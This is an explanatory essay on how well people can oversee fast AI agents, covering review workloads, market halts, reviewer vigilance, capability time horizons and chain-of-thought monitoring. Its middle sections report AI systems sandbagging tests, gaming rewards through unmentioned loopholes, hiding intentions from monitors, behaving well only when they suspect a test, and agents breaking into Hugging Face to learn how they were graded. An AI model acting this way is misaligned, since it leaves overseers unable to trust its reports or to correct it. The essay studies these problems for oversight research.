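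The figures show that people cannot read everything AI systems write, but people may still be able to oversee the work, because good oversight rarely requires reading all of it.

### One hour of work by a thousand agents

An agent that writes 100 tokens a second produces 360,000 tokens in an hour, or about 270,000 words. A person reading 240 words a minute would need nearly 19 hours to read them. At the measured speed of Claude Fable 5.1, an hour's output is about 168,000 words, which would take 11.7 hours to read. At 750 tokens a second, an hour's output would take about 140 hours to read.

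These are upper limits, since agents spend part of their time waiting for programs to run and websites to load. But organisations use many agents at once. The table shows what people would have to read if 1,000 agents wrote continuously for an hour at the speed of Claude Fable 5.1.

| What people read | Words | Reading time | What they miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 168 million | 11,700 hours | Only what they overlook |
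| The full output of 10 randomly chosen agents | 1.7 million | 117 hours | Anything the other 990 did |
| A 200-word summary from each agent | 200,000 | 14 hours | Anything the summaries omit |
| A single 2,000-word digest of those summaries | 2,000 | 8 minutes | Anything omitted at either stage |

To keep pace with the agents, an organisation would need one person reading at all times for each hour in the third column. It could afford 14 readers at a time, but hardly 11,700.

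Sampling works well for common faults and badly for rare ones. If a share $f$ of the agents is doing something harmful, the chance that a sample of $n$ agents includes at least one of them is about

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

If people read the work of ten randomly chosen agents, they have a 65% chance of including one at fault when one agent in ten is, but only a 10% chance when one in a hundred is. If one agent in a hundred misbehaves every hour and readers draw a new sample of ten each hour, they have a 91% chance of including at least one misbehaving agent within a day. That is soon enough to correct recurring misbehavior, but not to stop an agent from deleting a database.

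Summaries have a different weakness, because their writer may not recognise what matters. An agent that deletes the only backups because it mistakes them for duplicates may truthfully report only that it has freed up storage. A second model could write the summary instead, but it may make the same mistake as the first.

A better way to reduce the work is to have people review actions instead of text. If decisions arrive at a rate of $\lambda$ an hour and each takes one person $t$ hours, the number of people who must be at work is

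$$N=\lambda t$$

Suppose each of the 1,000 agents takes one action an hour that nobody can undo, and a reviewer needs five minutes to check it. The organisation then needs about 83 reviewers working at once, however many words the agents write. If it makes nine out of ten of those actions reversible, it needs only eight or nine reviewers. The number of reviewers needed therefore depends much more on how many serious decisions the agents make than on how fast they write. The number of serious decisions grows with the number of agents, unless the organisation limits what each one may do.

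### Markets that move faster than traders

Financial markets have lived with this problem for longer than most industries. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index fell by almost 1,000 points, about 9% below its level the day before, and recovered most of the loss within minutes. The two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, described how the "flash crash" developed in a joint report that September:

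1. At 2:32 pm, an investment firm started an automatic program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed for 9% of the previous minute's trading volume and ignored the price.
2. High-frequency trading firms, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other.
3. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster, although few buyers wanted to keep the contracts.
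4. In 14 seconds, the high-frequency firms traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.
5. At 2:45:28, a safeguard at the futures exchange automatically stopped trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to rise.

No trader could have worked out in five seconds what was happening. The pause helped because it broke the cycle of selling and gave buyers time to return. Prices of individual shares stayed erratic for longer, with some trades at a cent and others at $100,000, and exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. The regulators took almost five months to publish their explanation, and it was incomplete. In 2015 US prosecutors charged a trader in London, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel.

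Most events of this kind are too small and brief for anyone to notice. In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, Johnson and colleagues (2013) searched US share prices from 2006 to early 2011 for sudden crashes and spikes. They defined a crash as at least ten price falls in a row, totalling more than 0.8%, within 1.5 seconds, and a spike as the same pattern of rises. They found 18,520 events, about fifteen per trading day. Events were much more common at durations below roughly one second, where the researchers concluded that computers were trading mainly with each other. For comparison, they note that a chess grandmaster needs about 0.65 seconds to realise that the king is in check.

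The cause of mini flash crashes in the stock market is in dispute. Golub, Keane and Poon (2012) attribute most of them to a type of order that US market rules allow, rather than to speed itself. Whatever the cause, the crashes were over before people could intervene. They did little lasting damage, which shows that a process can be too fast for people without being a catastrophe.

Even 45 minutes can be too little time if people do not understand the fault. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital switched on new software that it had installed on only seven of its eight servers, and obsolete code on the eighth began sending unintended orders. Staff soon saw that something was wrong, but they guessed that the new software was to blame and removed it from the seven servers that were working properly. This made the problem worse, and the firm lost over $460 million.

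Markets now have stronger automatic halts. For large US shares, exchanges set a permitted price range, usually 5% either side of the average price over the last five minutes. If trading is stuck at the edge of that range for 15 seconds, it stops for five minutes. If the whole market falls 7% or 13% from the previous day's close, all trading can stop for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The 7% halt stopped trading four times in March 2020, early in the pandemic.

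Trading halts can also do harm. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that closed its stock market for the rest of the day if it fell 7%. Investors rushed to sell before trading stopped. The rule closed the market twice in four days, and the authorities abandoned it. On 24 August 2015, nearly 1,300 halts in US securities made it harder for traders to work out what some funds were worth.

As with trading halts in markets, people can set limits in advance that pause an AI agent, and use the pause to think. But markets have the advantage that prices are easy to measure and most people can wait five minutes to sell a share. An organisation that uses agents can count deletions, payments or unexpected network connections, but it has no single measure of whether an agent has misunderstood its task.

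### How well people review machine work

People are poor at watching for rare events. In 1948 Norman Mackworth published experiments prompted by the lapses of wartime radar operators. Participants watched a pointer move around a dial in equal steps and reported the occasional double step. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour and about 25% in the second.

People are more likely to miss things that are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to find tools in cluttered images, as airport staff look for weapons in luggage. Participants missed 7% of the tools when 50% of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found no such effect in an easier search when people could correct hasty responses, so letting reviewers undo their decisions may help too.

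If reviewers of AI work behave in the same way, they miss a larger share of errors as AI improves, but fewer errors get through for the same amount of work. Suppose AI makes errors in 10% of its work and reviewers miss 16% of them. Then 1.6 errors get through per 100 items. If AI improves until it makes errors in only 1% of its work, and reviewers miss 30% of those, 0.3 get through per 100 items. But if the organisation then has AI do a hundred times as much work, 30 errors get through for every 1.6 before, even if reviewers could read a hundred times as much.

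Reviewers may also trust a wrong answer even when they can see it clearly. This tendency, called automation bias, is robust and hard to reduce, according to research summarised in *Can Artificial Intelligence Destroy Future Industry* (Terziyan, Gryshko and colleagues, 2025). The paper cites an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with advice that supposedly came from an AI system. The advice was deliberately wrong for 12 of the 50 images. Very experienced radiologists gave the right rating for 82% of images when the advice was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. Experience therefore reduced the bias but did not remove it. The paper also cites a review of 35 studies, which found that explanations from the AI can make the bias worse if users do not think critically about them.

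The experiment contained far more wrong advice than a good system gives, so it does not show that AI makes screening worse. MASAI, a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, suggests that AI can improve screening. AI sorted the mammograms by risk, so that one radiologist read most of them and two read the riskiest. This found 29% more cancers with 44% less reading than the usual practice of having two radiologists read every mammogram. People can cope with a large volume if something directs their attention well. In screening, doctors also eventually learn which patients had cancer, so they can check whether the sorting works, but few organisations get such reliable feedback on what their AI agents do.

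### Approving what coding agents do

Coding agents often ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. In *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent approve 93% of these requests. This rate alone doesn't show that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 93% of requests if that share were harmless. To judge the users, we would need to know how many of the harmful requests they refused.

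Experience also changes how people supervise. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent work without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. But experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to watch the agent and step in when needed instead of approving every step. This may be a sensible use of attention, but it works only if they notice trouble before a harmful command has run.

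Evidence on code review is also mixed. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers working on software they knew well. The programmers accepted less than 44% of the code that AI suggested, and three quarters of them said they read every line. This careful review slowed them down. They took 19% longer with AI than without it, although they believed it had made them faster. The AI tools of 2026 are much better, so the slowdown may no longer exist, but better tools also give people less reason to read every line.

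In a survey of over 1,100 developers, published by the software company Sonar in January 2026, 96% said they did not fully trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48% said they always checked it before adding it to a project. 38% said it was harder to review than code from colleagues.

Reviewers also have more to read. Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, analysed data from over 10,000 developers in *The AI Productivity Paradox* (2025). Teams that used AI heavily completed 98% more pull requests (proposed changes that a colleague usually reviews), but reviews took 91% longer. Faros did not randomly assign teams to use AI, so other differences between the teams may explain part of these results. If the figures are right, review was already becoming a bottleneck before agents wrote most of the code at some companies. A company can respond by hiring reviewers,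 slowing the agents down or reviewing less carefully, and the last option has no immediate downside.

### Whether reviewers lose their skills

Reviewers need to know enough to recognise a mistake, and they may learn less or forget more when AI does the work. The studies on this differ greatly in how much they can prove:

| Study | Design | Result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues (2025) | 19 doctors at four Polish clinics, before and after AI arrived | Found fewer growths in colonoscopies without AI | No control group |
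| Shen and Tamkin (2026) | 52 programmers learning an unfamiliar tool, with AI help assigned at random | Scored 50% on a quiz with AI help, 67% without | One short session |
| Bastani and colleagues (2025) | Nearly 1,000 Turkish pupils, with AI help in mathematics assigned by class | Did 48% better in practice, but 17% worse in a later exam without AI | Learners, not experts |
| Gerlich (2025) | Survey of 666 people | Frequent AI users scored lower on critical thinking | Cause and effect unclear |

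The two randomized experiments are the strongest evidence, but their participants were learning something new. The experiments show that AI can prevent people from acquiring a skill. Only the colonoscopy study directly tests whether AI use makes people lose a skill they already have, and it was observational.

Terziyan and colleagues overstate this research when they see a "clear trajectory of human cognitive degradation" in it. They acknowledge that the studies are not definitive proof, and they also cite an analysis of 51 studies in which students who used ChatGPT did much better on measures of learning.

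How people use AI seems to strongly affect whether they keep their skills. In the Turkish experiment, a second group had an AI tutor that gave hints instead of answers. These pupils did 127% better than the control group in practice sessions and about as well in the exam. Practice can also preserve a skill. In 2013 the US aviation regulator advised airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, because it feared that constant use of the autopilot would weaken their skills. An organisation could likewise have its reviewers do part of the work without AI, though this would slow them down somewhat.

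Skill loss is easier to prevent than overload, because practice may preserve a reviewer's judgement but cannot enable anyone to read 2,800 words a minute.

### One alarm, and a thousand targets

On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet command centre when a satellite system reported the launch of an American nuclear missile, and then four more. He had minutes to decide what to tell his superiors, and he told them it was a false alarm. He expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had in fact detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

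Petrov is the standard example of why a person should be able to stop a machine from causing a disaster, but he had several advantages. He faced a single alarm and could check it against a second source. He knew things about nuclear strategy and the system's weaknesses that the system did not take into account. His superiors would have had to make further decisions before anyone launched a missile. Even so, he later admitted that he had been far from certain.

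The United States and Israel began a war against Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven, Palantir's military system that uses AI, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). That is one target every 86 seconds on average, but this average does not measure how long people had to consider each one.

The conclusion does not follow, because several people can review different targets at the same time. By the formula $N=\lambda t$, at about 42 targets an hour, ten reviewers could spend 14 minutes on each target, and a hundred could spend almost two and a half hours. Staff may also have studied some of the targets long before the war. But what matters is the step that allows the least time per target. If a single commander had to approve every strike on the day, that commander had at most 86 seconds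 for each on average, however carefully others had prepared them.

One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek describes press reports in which US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Palantir's Maven system reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, and said a human makes the final decision.

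These accounts may be compatible. Software can work exactly as designed on old information, and a person can make the final decision while relying too heavily on what the software presents. But they imply different remedies. If the intelligence was out of date, extra time would have helped only if somebody had used it to get newer information, as Petrov could with his radar. If people ignored warnings, somebody had already noticed the danger, and the organisation failed in how it responded. A slower pace would have been enough only if reviewers trusted the system because they had too little time to question it.

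Nobody can yet say whether speed caused the deaths in Minab. Investigators could find out by establishing who reviewed the target, how long they spent on it, what information they saw and whether they had the power to remove it from the list.

### What would settle the question

Most of the evidence so far comes from simple laboratory tasks, medicine, or outdated coding tools. A direct test would place harmless copies of serious faults in agents' real work and measure how many of them people catch in time. Airport scanners already do something similar. They sometimes insert an image of a weapon into a scan of ordinary luggage, which shows how alert the staff are and gives them more practice at finding rare items.

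An AI company could plant faults in its agents' work and randomly assign reviewers to supervise one, ten or a hundred agents each, with the same tools and pay. The faults would have to be rare, since people search harder when they expect to find something. The company should count a fault as caught only if the reviewer stops it while the harm can still be prevented, because noticing a deletion afterwards does not bring the data back. It should also count how much harmless work the reviewers stop, since a reviewer could catch every fault by refusing everything.

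The company can afford such a test. To measure a catch rate to within about five percentage points, it needs roughly 400 planted faults in each group. If one item in a thousand contains a planted fault and each item takes a minute to review, the review for three groups takes about 20,000 hours, or ten people working for a year.

If reviewers with better tools can oversee a hundred agents and catch nearly as large a share of faults as when they oversee one, the tools can make up for human slowness, and there is little reason to limit AI on grounds of speed alone. If the catch rate falls steeply as agents are added, whatever tools reviewers have, organisations should limit how many irreversible actions agents may take per reviewer. They would not need to cap the agents' intelligence, since a thousand mediocre agents can overwhelm a reviewer as easily as a few highly capable ones.

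## Whether people can still tell what a model can do and intends

How many agents one reviewer can safely supervise depends partly on the underlying model's ability, meaning what it can achieve when it tries, and its aims, meaning what it tends to do when it has a choice. Testing a model's ability does not reveal its aims, just as a lock-picking test would not show whether a locksmith is honest. Many researchers speak of a model's propensities instead of its aims, because a model can reliably tend towards something without having anything like a human intention.

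To measure a model's ability, examiners need it to try as hard as it can, while to learn about its aims, they need it to behave as it would if nobody were checking. Both ability and aims become harder to test as models improve. If a model solves every task in a test, examiners learn only that its limit is higher than the test can measure. And the better a model understands its situation, the more likely it is to notice that it is being tested.

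A model may also fail a test of ability on purpose. In 2024 Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet an arithmetic test, along with documents indicating that a high score would lead its developers to remove some of its skills. Its accuracy fell from 99% to 34%.

### Time horizons

The best-known measure of what AI agents can do is METR's time horizon, which expresses the difficulty of a task as the time a skilled person needs for it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure:

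1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt each task, and averages the times of those who succeed.
2. An AI agent attempts every task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time $t$.

The curve has the form

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$ the chance is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon.

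A horizon of 27 hours refers to tasks that take people 27 hours. Agents usually finish several times faster than people, but an agent with this horizon is not reliable on tasks of that length. If $\beta$ were 1, it would reach an 80% success rate only on tasks that take people 6.75 hours or less.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which introduced the measure in 2025, reported a horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a faster doubling time of about 3.6 months. If that pace held, the horizon would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in a little under two years.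 To confirm a horizon that long, METR would need people to spend a year on each task.

### Where the tests run out

METR already had too few long tasks at the start of 2026. Its January suite contained 228 tasks, including 31 that take people eight hours or more, but METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. A few weeks later, METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the model had nearly exhausted the test, so the data could hardly distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one. By May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

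The harder tasks in the November update raised this ceiling, but longer tasks are expensive. If METR wanted three experts to attempt each of a hundred 40-hour tasks, it would need 12,000 hours of skilled work, or about six years of full-time work for one person. At the current pace, a model with a 27-hour horizon would be followed about two months later by one with a 40-hour horizon.

The other problem, which more money would not solve, is that METR measures models by comparing them with people. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks. When a task has an open-ended score, such as how fast a program runs, examiners can still record that one model beats another. They can no longer express the difference as the time a person would need, because no one in the comparison group achieved such a result, however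 long they took. METR could recruit stronger experts, but these are scarce, and for some tasks a model may already be better than all of them.

The existing figures are also uncertain in ways that do not depend on length. METR (2026) estimated several sources of error in March, and ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data in November:

| Possible error | Effect on the 50% horizon | Estimate by |
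|---|---|---|
| Noise in the human times | True horizons of the best models perhaps 30% lower, and anything from 0% to 60% lower is possible | METR |
| Leaving out people who tried and failed | True horizons 28% to 47% higher | ErnestScribbler |
| Human times that are consistently too long or too short | True horizons up to 2.3 times higher or lower | ErnestScribbler |

The doubling time is much more certain than the horizons. It changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. However, METR may have used stronger experts for the harder tasks, which would distort the trend as well.

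Even an exact time horizon would be hard to interpret. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared how long tasks take people with how hard they were for 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 took much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more generally that AI capability has no scale like Celsius for temperature, where each extra unit always represents the same amount of change. People can therefore say that a particular measure of the gap between AI and its overseers has doubled, but not that the gap itself has.

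### From tests to real work

Performance in pre-release tests also does not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a model will be once people use it, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap". *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), an earlier review of safety evaluations, found the same and added that benchmarks often fail to establish the upper limit of what a model can do.

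Tests can make a model look more capable than it is. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, whereas most jobs involve colleagues, unwritten knowledge and goals that change. Developers can also train a model on any task that a computer can grade, so models tend to be unusually good at the tasks that are easiest to test (METR, 2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) tried to measure the difference between performance on tests and on real work, using data from inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the horizons he extrapolated from METR's trend were 33 times as long as those for real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. Some of that difference may come from the extrapolation, because he did not use METR's own measurements of the same models.

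Tests can also make a model look less capable than it is. They measure what it did with the tools, instructions and time that the examiners gave it, and a determined user with more of each may get it to do more. Underrating a model is worse for safety than overrating it, because a company that underrates its model may give it access that it can misuse, while overrating it wastes money on precautions.

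METR has begun to test work with no clear right answer, such as designing a new evaluation. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is somewhat reassuring about current models. But such tests rely on graders who can judge the work better than the model can, so they too will stop working if models overtake the graders. AI critics might then help the graders, though the debate experiments found limits to such help.

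Evaluators already depend on what developers tell them. METR (2026) reviewed Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and judged it a substantial step above an earlier Claude model on checkable tasks. Its main evidence was one task, speeding up the training of a small language model, and information that Anthropic supplied in a questionnaire and an interview. METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research, but was not certain. Even in the later assessment for which Anthropic shared confidential material, METR found that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to combine it.

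### What good behaviour in a test is worth

To study a model's aims, researchers often build a honeypot, a situation in which the model seems to have a chance to gain something by breaking a rule. Breaking the rule gives researchers definite evidence about the model's aims, but good behavior can mean either that the model lacks the aim being tested for or that it recognized the test.

A calculation shows how quickly this ambiguity destroys the value of a test. Let $p$ be the probability, before testing, that a model has a dangerous aim, $c$ the chance that the test exposes such a model if the model does not recognise the test, and $r$ the chance that it does recognise the test and behaves well for that reason. If the test never accuses a safe model, the probability that a model which passes is dangerous is

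$$P(\text{dangerous} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{p\,\bigl(1-c(1-r)\bigr)}{1-p\,c\,(1-r)}$$

If a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and a test catches 60% of dangerous models that don't recognise it and passes all safe ones, how much a pass reduces the probability of danger depends on how often dangerous models recognise the test. If they never do, a pass reduces it to 9%. If they recognise the test 90% of the time, and always pass when they do, a pass reduces it only to 19%. Running a thousand such tests adds little if the model recognises nearly all of them for the same reasons.

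Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured it with 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use. Models estimated how likely each one was to be a test. The score was how often a randomly chosen test received a higher probability than a randomly chosen example of real use, so guessing would score 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83%, and people scored 92%.

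These models had been told to look for tests. System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, show how often models bring up the possibility unprompted. According to the September 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 13% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated audits included a remark by the model that it might be in a test. When Apollo Research tested Claude Opus 4.6 early in 2026, such remarks were so frequent that Apollo thought it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

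The 13% and the 83% are not comparable, because a model that can recognise most tests when asked may seldom consider whether it is being tested when not asked. A model may also suspect a test without writing so, which means that counts of written remarks give only a minimum for how often models suspect one.

Evaluation awareness affects how models behave. In a September 2025 study, Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained o3 not to take covert actions, such as secretly withholding information from its user. Across 26 tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%, but the trained model also reasoned more often about being tested. When the researchers altered that reasoning, the model took fewer covert actions if it believed it was being tested and more if it believed it was not. The improvement was therefore partly real and partly due to the model believing it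 was being tested, and the researchers could not determine the exact share of each.

### What a chain of thought can reveal

The study by Schoen and colleagues was possible only because o3 wrote out its reasoning. A model's chain of thought often contains frank evidence of its aims. Malo Bourgon, who heads MIRI, told Canadian members of parliament about models under test that wrote out how they intended to deceive people (openparliament.ca). Such text would also have given early warning of the breach at Hugging Face.

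But a model's written reasoning can leave out what actually determined its answer. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025):

1. They asked a model a multiple-choice question and recorded its answer.
2. They asked again with a hint added, for example that a Stanford professor favours answer A.
3. If the model switched to the suggested answer, they concluded that it had used the hint.
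4. They checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both mentioned it less often on harder questions. The experiment also included training environments where models could earn reward through a loophole. The models learned to exploit the loophole almost every time, but in most environments they mentioned doing so in fewer than 2% of cases.

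These numbers are discouraging, but following a hint takes little thought. In August 2025, METR repeated the experiment with hints that took several steps to use, and the models almost always revealed in writing that they had used them. The same probably applies to dangerous behaviour. A model can flatter its user without writing out a plan, but it would struggle to organise a long sabotage without writing one.

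*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures how much models can do without writing out their reasoning. Models had to answer questions from 43 benchmarks immediately, with no chain of thought. GPT-5.5 reached a 50% success rate on questions that take people about three minutes. This time horizon has doubled roughly once a year since 2019, far more slowly than the horizon for agents that can reason in text. If that rate continues, it will reach about 24 minutes in three years. For now, models still have to reason in text that people could read to do anything that would take a person hours of thought.

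OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) is also fairly encouraging. In 24 test environments, monitors that read a model's chain of thought detected misbehaviour much better than monitors that saw only its actions, and models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor. Reinforcement learning at the scale then in use had not noticeably made the chain of thought less informative.

How long people can read a model's reasoning depends largely on developers. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that if developers penalise a model for writing down bad intentions, it can learn to misbehave without writing them down. Developers can avoid this by never rewarding or punishing the chain of thought, but they have to tolerate text that is sometimes embarrassing. Readable reasoning could also be lost if developers build models that do more of their reasoning in internal numbers instead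 of words, which might make the models better. Three minutes of unwritten reasoning may be enough for a model to decide to mislead a reader, even if it is too little to plan a whole campaign.

### What researchers can read inside a model

A model's internal activity is a long list of numbers that changes with every word it reads or writes. Researchers can record all these numbers, which nobody can do with a human brain, but the numbers have no labels. To find meaning in them, researchers often use a probe. They run the model on many examples of, say, honest and deceptive answers, look for a pattern in the numbers that separates the two groups, and then check for that pattern in new answers.

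Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research built such a probe for the model Llama 3.3 70B in 2025. When set to wrongly flag 1% of ordinary answers, it caught 95% to 99% of deceptive ones in their tests. At that rate, if a company's model writes a million honest answers a day, the probe raises 10,000 false alarms. The probe may also learn to detect something that merely accompanies deception in the examples. Nobody can check this in real use, because the only certain examples of deception are those that researchers set up.

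The best evidence comes from experiments in which the experimenters already know the model's true abilities or aims. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's internal activity and training data found it, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. Access beyond conversation therefore matters, and outside evaluators often lack it. But the teams knew there was something to find, and the training data contained strong clues.

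If researchers find the pattern of internal activity that goes with suspecting a test, they can also weaken it while the model works and see whether the model behaves worse. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that misbehaviour increased in some tests, though the company still concluded that the model was better aligned than its predecessors. To check whether the method works, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write code in one style when it believed it was in a test and in another style otherwise. When they weakened the pattern, the model switched to the style it used outside tests, even when the prompt contained signs of a test.

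This directly addresses the problem with honeypots, but only for a pattern that researchers have located. A model may represent the possibility of a test in several ways, and weakening one may leave the others intact. If misbehaviour doesn't increase, either the model has no bad aims to reveal or it still treats the situation as a possible test.

### The *Personal Statement on AI Risk*

In September 2026 a researcher at OpenAI argued that these methods are running out of time. The author of the *Personal Statement on AI Risk* was an early developer of the proof checker Lean and helped to pioneer the training of chains of thought at OpenAI, so this is a warning from someone who helped to build the systems in question. The argument has four steps:

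1. Training gives models, and groups of models working together, goals that nobody intended, and they often do extreme things to achieve them.
2. The power to overrule people would give such models many new ways to achieve those goals.
3. Nobody should therefore be confident that a powerful model will keep within its limits once it realises that people no longer constrain it.
4. No test can show otherwise, because models now understand their circumstances too well to mistake a test for real freedom. They will behave well in every honeypot and argue persuasively that people should trust them.

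The last step is the new one, and it implies that future evidence will be lopsided. Scores on alignment tests will rise like scores on any other benchmark, but we may learn almost nothing from them. The most capable models whose good behaviour still counts as evidence may already exist. What people learned from models before this point is alarming. The main example is the recent incidents with groups of agents, some of which sacrificed themselves for the benefit of the group. Even someone who knew every mistake in the training would not have predicted that, and the lesson drawn is that "one does not actually get what one trains for".

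This conflicts with using evidence to decide how fast to proceed. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said in the same month that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. *OpenAI scientist urges slowdown on AI race amid safety fears* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that he called for voluntary slowdowns and for shared safety thresholds that auditors, governments or international bodies would enforce. According to the statement, outside oversight and coordination are welcome, but pacing alone will not limit the long-term risk. If models recognise the tests for a safety threshold, a lab can pass honestly, with excellent results, and still be wrong about what its models can do or intend.

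The author also fears that people will stop noticing. Human researchers are losing both the ability and the will to take ownership of research that models carry out, and models may already be giving biased advice on how to align their successors. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West of the Swiss university EPFL had issued a similar warning in June. TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up* reports their view that there is a "narrowing window to understand AI". They argue that AI systems increasingly design and refine other AI systems, and that AI understands people increasingly well while people understand AI less. The second trend matters for testing because a model that can predict what an examiner expects has less need to guess whether it is being tested. Both trends are plausible, but the warning is a forecast. The OECD's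 *Experts Warn of AI Systems Evolving Beyond Human Understanding* lists the risk as a hazard because no harm has yet occurred.

### Replies to the statement

The incidents cited in support of this argument also give a reason to doubt its fourth step. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to find out how OpenAI graded them, so they evidently knew they were being tested, and they misbehaved anyway. Knowing about a test leads to good behaviour only if the model also understands what the examiners want to see and cares more about that than about its task. Tests can still expose models that don't meet both conditions. A possible reply is that developers will now train against this behaviour, and that the next models will have learned to avoid it during tests.

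Examiners can also use material that does not look like a test. OpenAI reported in December 2025 on a method that takes real conversations and has a new model write the next reply. Its models voiced suspicion of being tested about as rarely as they did in ordinary use. The method works well for chatbots but is harder to use for agents, because an agent's actions change the world it responds to, and someone has to simulate those changes. It also covers only situations that have already come up, and no past conversation contains a real opportunity to escape human control.

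A model that can never be sure whether it is being tested may behave well at all times, much as the chance of an audit deters people from cheating on their taxes. But this deterrent fails once people can no longer act against a model that misbehaves. That is the situation in step three, where the deterrent is needed most.

The strongest reply seems to be evidence from inside the model. The author's argument is mostly about behaviour, and a model that controls its behaviour perfectly may not control the numbers inside it. The experiments with hidden objectives and altered suspicions show that researchers can sometimes learn things that a model's behaviour does not reveal. But in those experiments researchers had planted the objectives or knew which patterns to look for, and nobody has shown that the methods would find an aim that arose by itself in a model trying to conceal it. "Almost nothing"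 is therefore too pessimistic a description of what future experiments can teach, but a lab that offers good behaviour as evidence of safety now also has to show that the model did not recognise the test.

Developers who cannot tell what a model intends can still limit its access based on what it could do, but they then rely more heavily on capability tests. If those tests underestimate the model, the restrictions will be too weak, and the developers may find out only when they have to stop the model.

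## Whether a failing system can be stopped and the harm contained

Developers who misjudge a model may still avoid serious harm if they stop it soon enough. A response has five steps. People or their tools must detect a sign of trouble, recognise what it means, decide what to do, and act on the decision. They then have to recover, which means repairing the damage and making sure the trouble does not start again. The speed of AI systems, the ease of copying them and society's dependence on them make each step harder in a different way:

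| Step | Speed | Copying | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | The harm may be over before anyone looks | Small signs are scattered over many logs | Unusual activity is hard to spot in a system that is always busy |
| Recognise | Evidence arrives faster than people can read it | Alerts that look separate may belong to one event | People who rely on a system expect its faults to be harmless |
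| Decide | There is little time to consult anyone | Nobody may have authority over every copy | Stopping hurts users, so people want more certainty first |
| Act | A manual stop may come too late | One missed copy can start the process again | Essential services may stop too |
| Recover | There are more actions to trace and undo | Hidden copies may return later | People need a substitute in the meantime |

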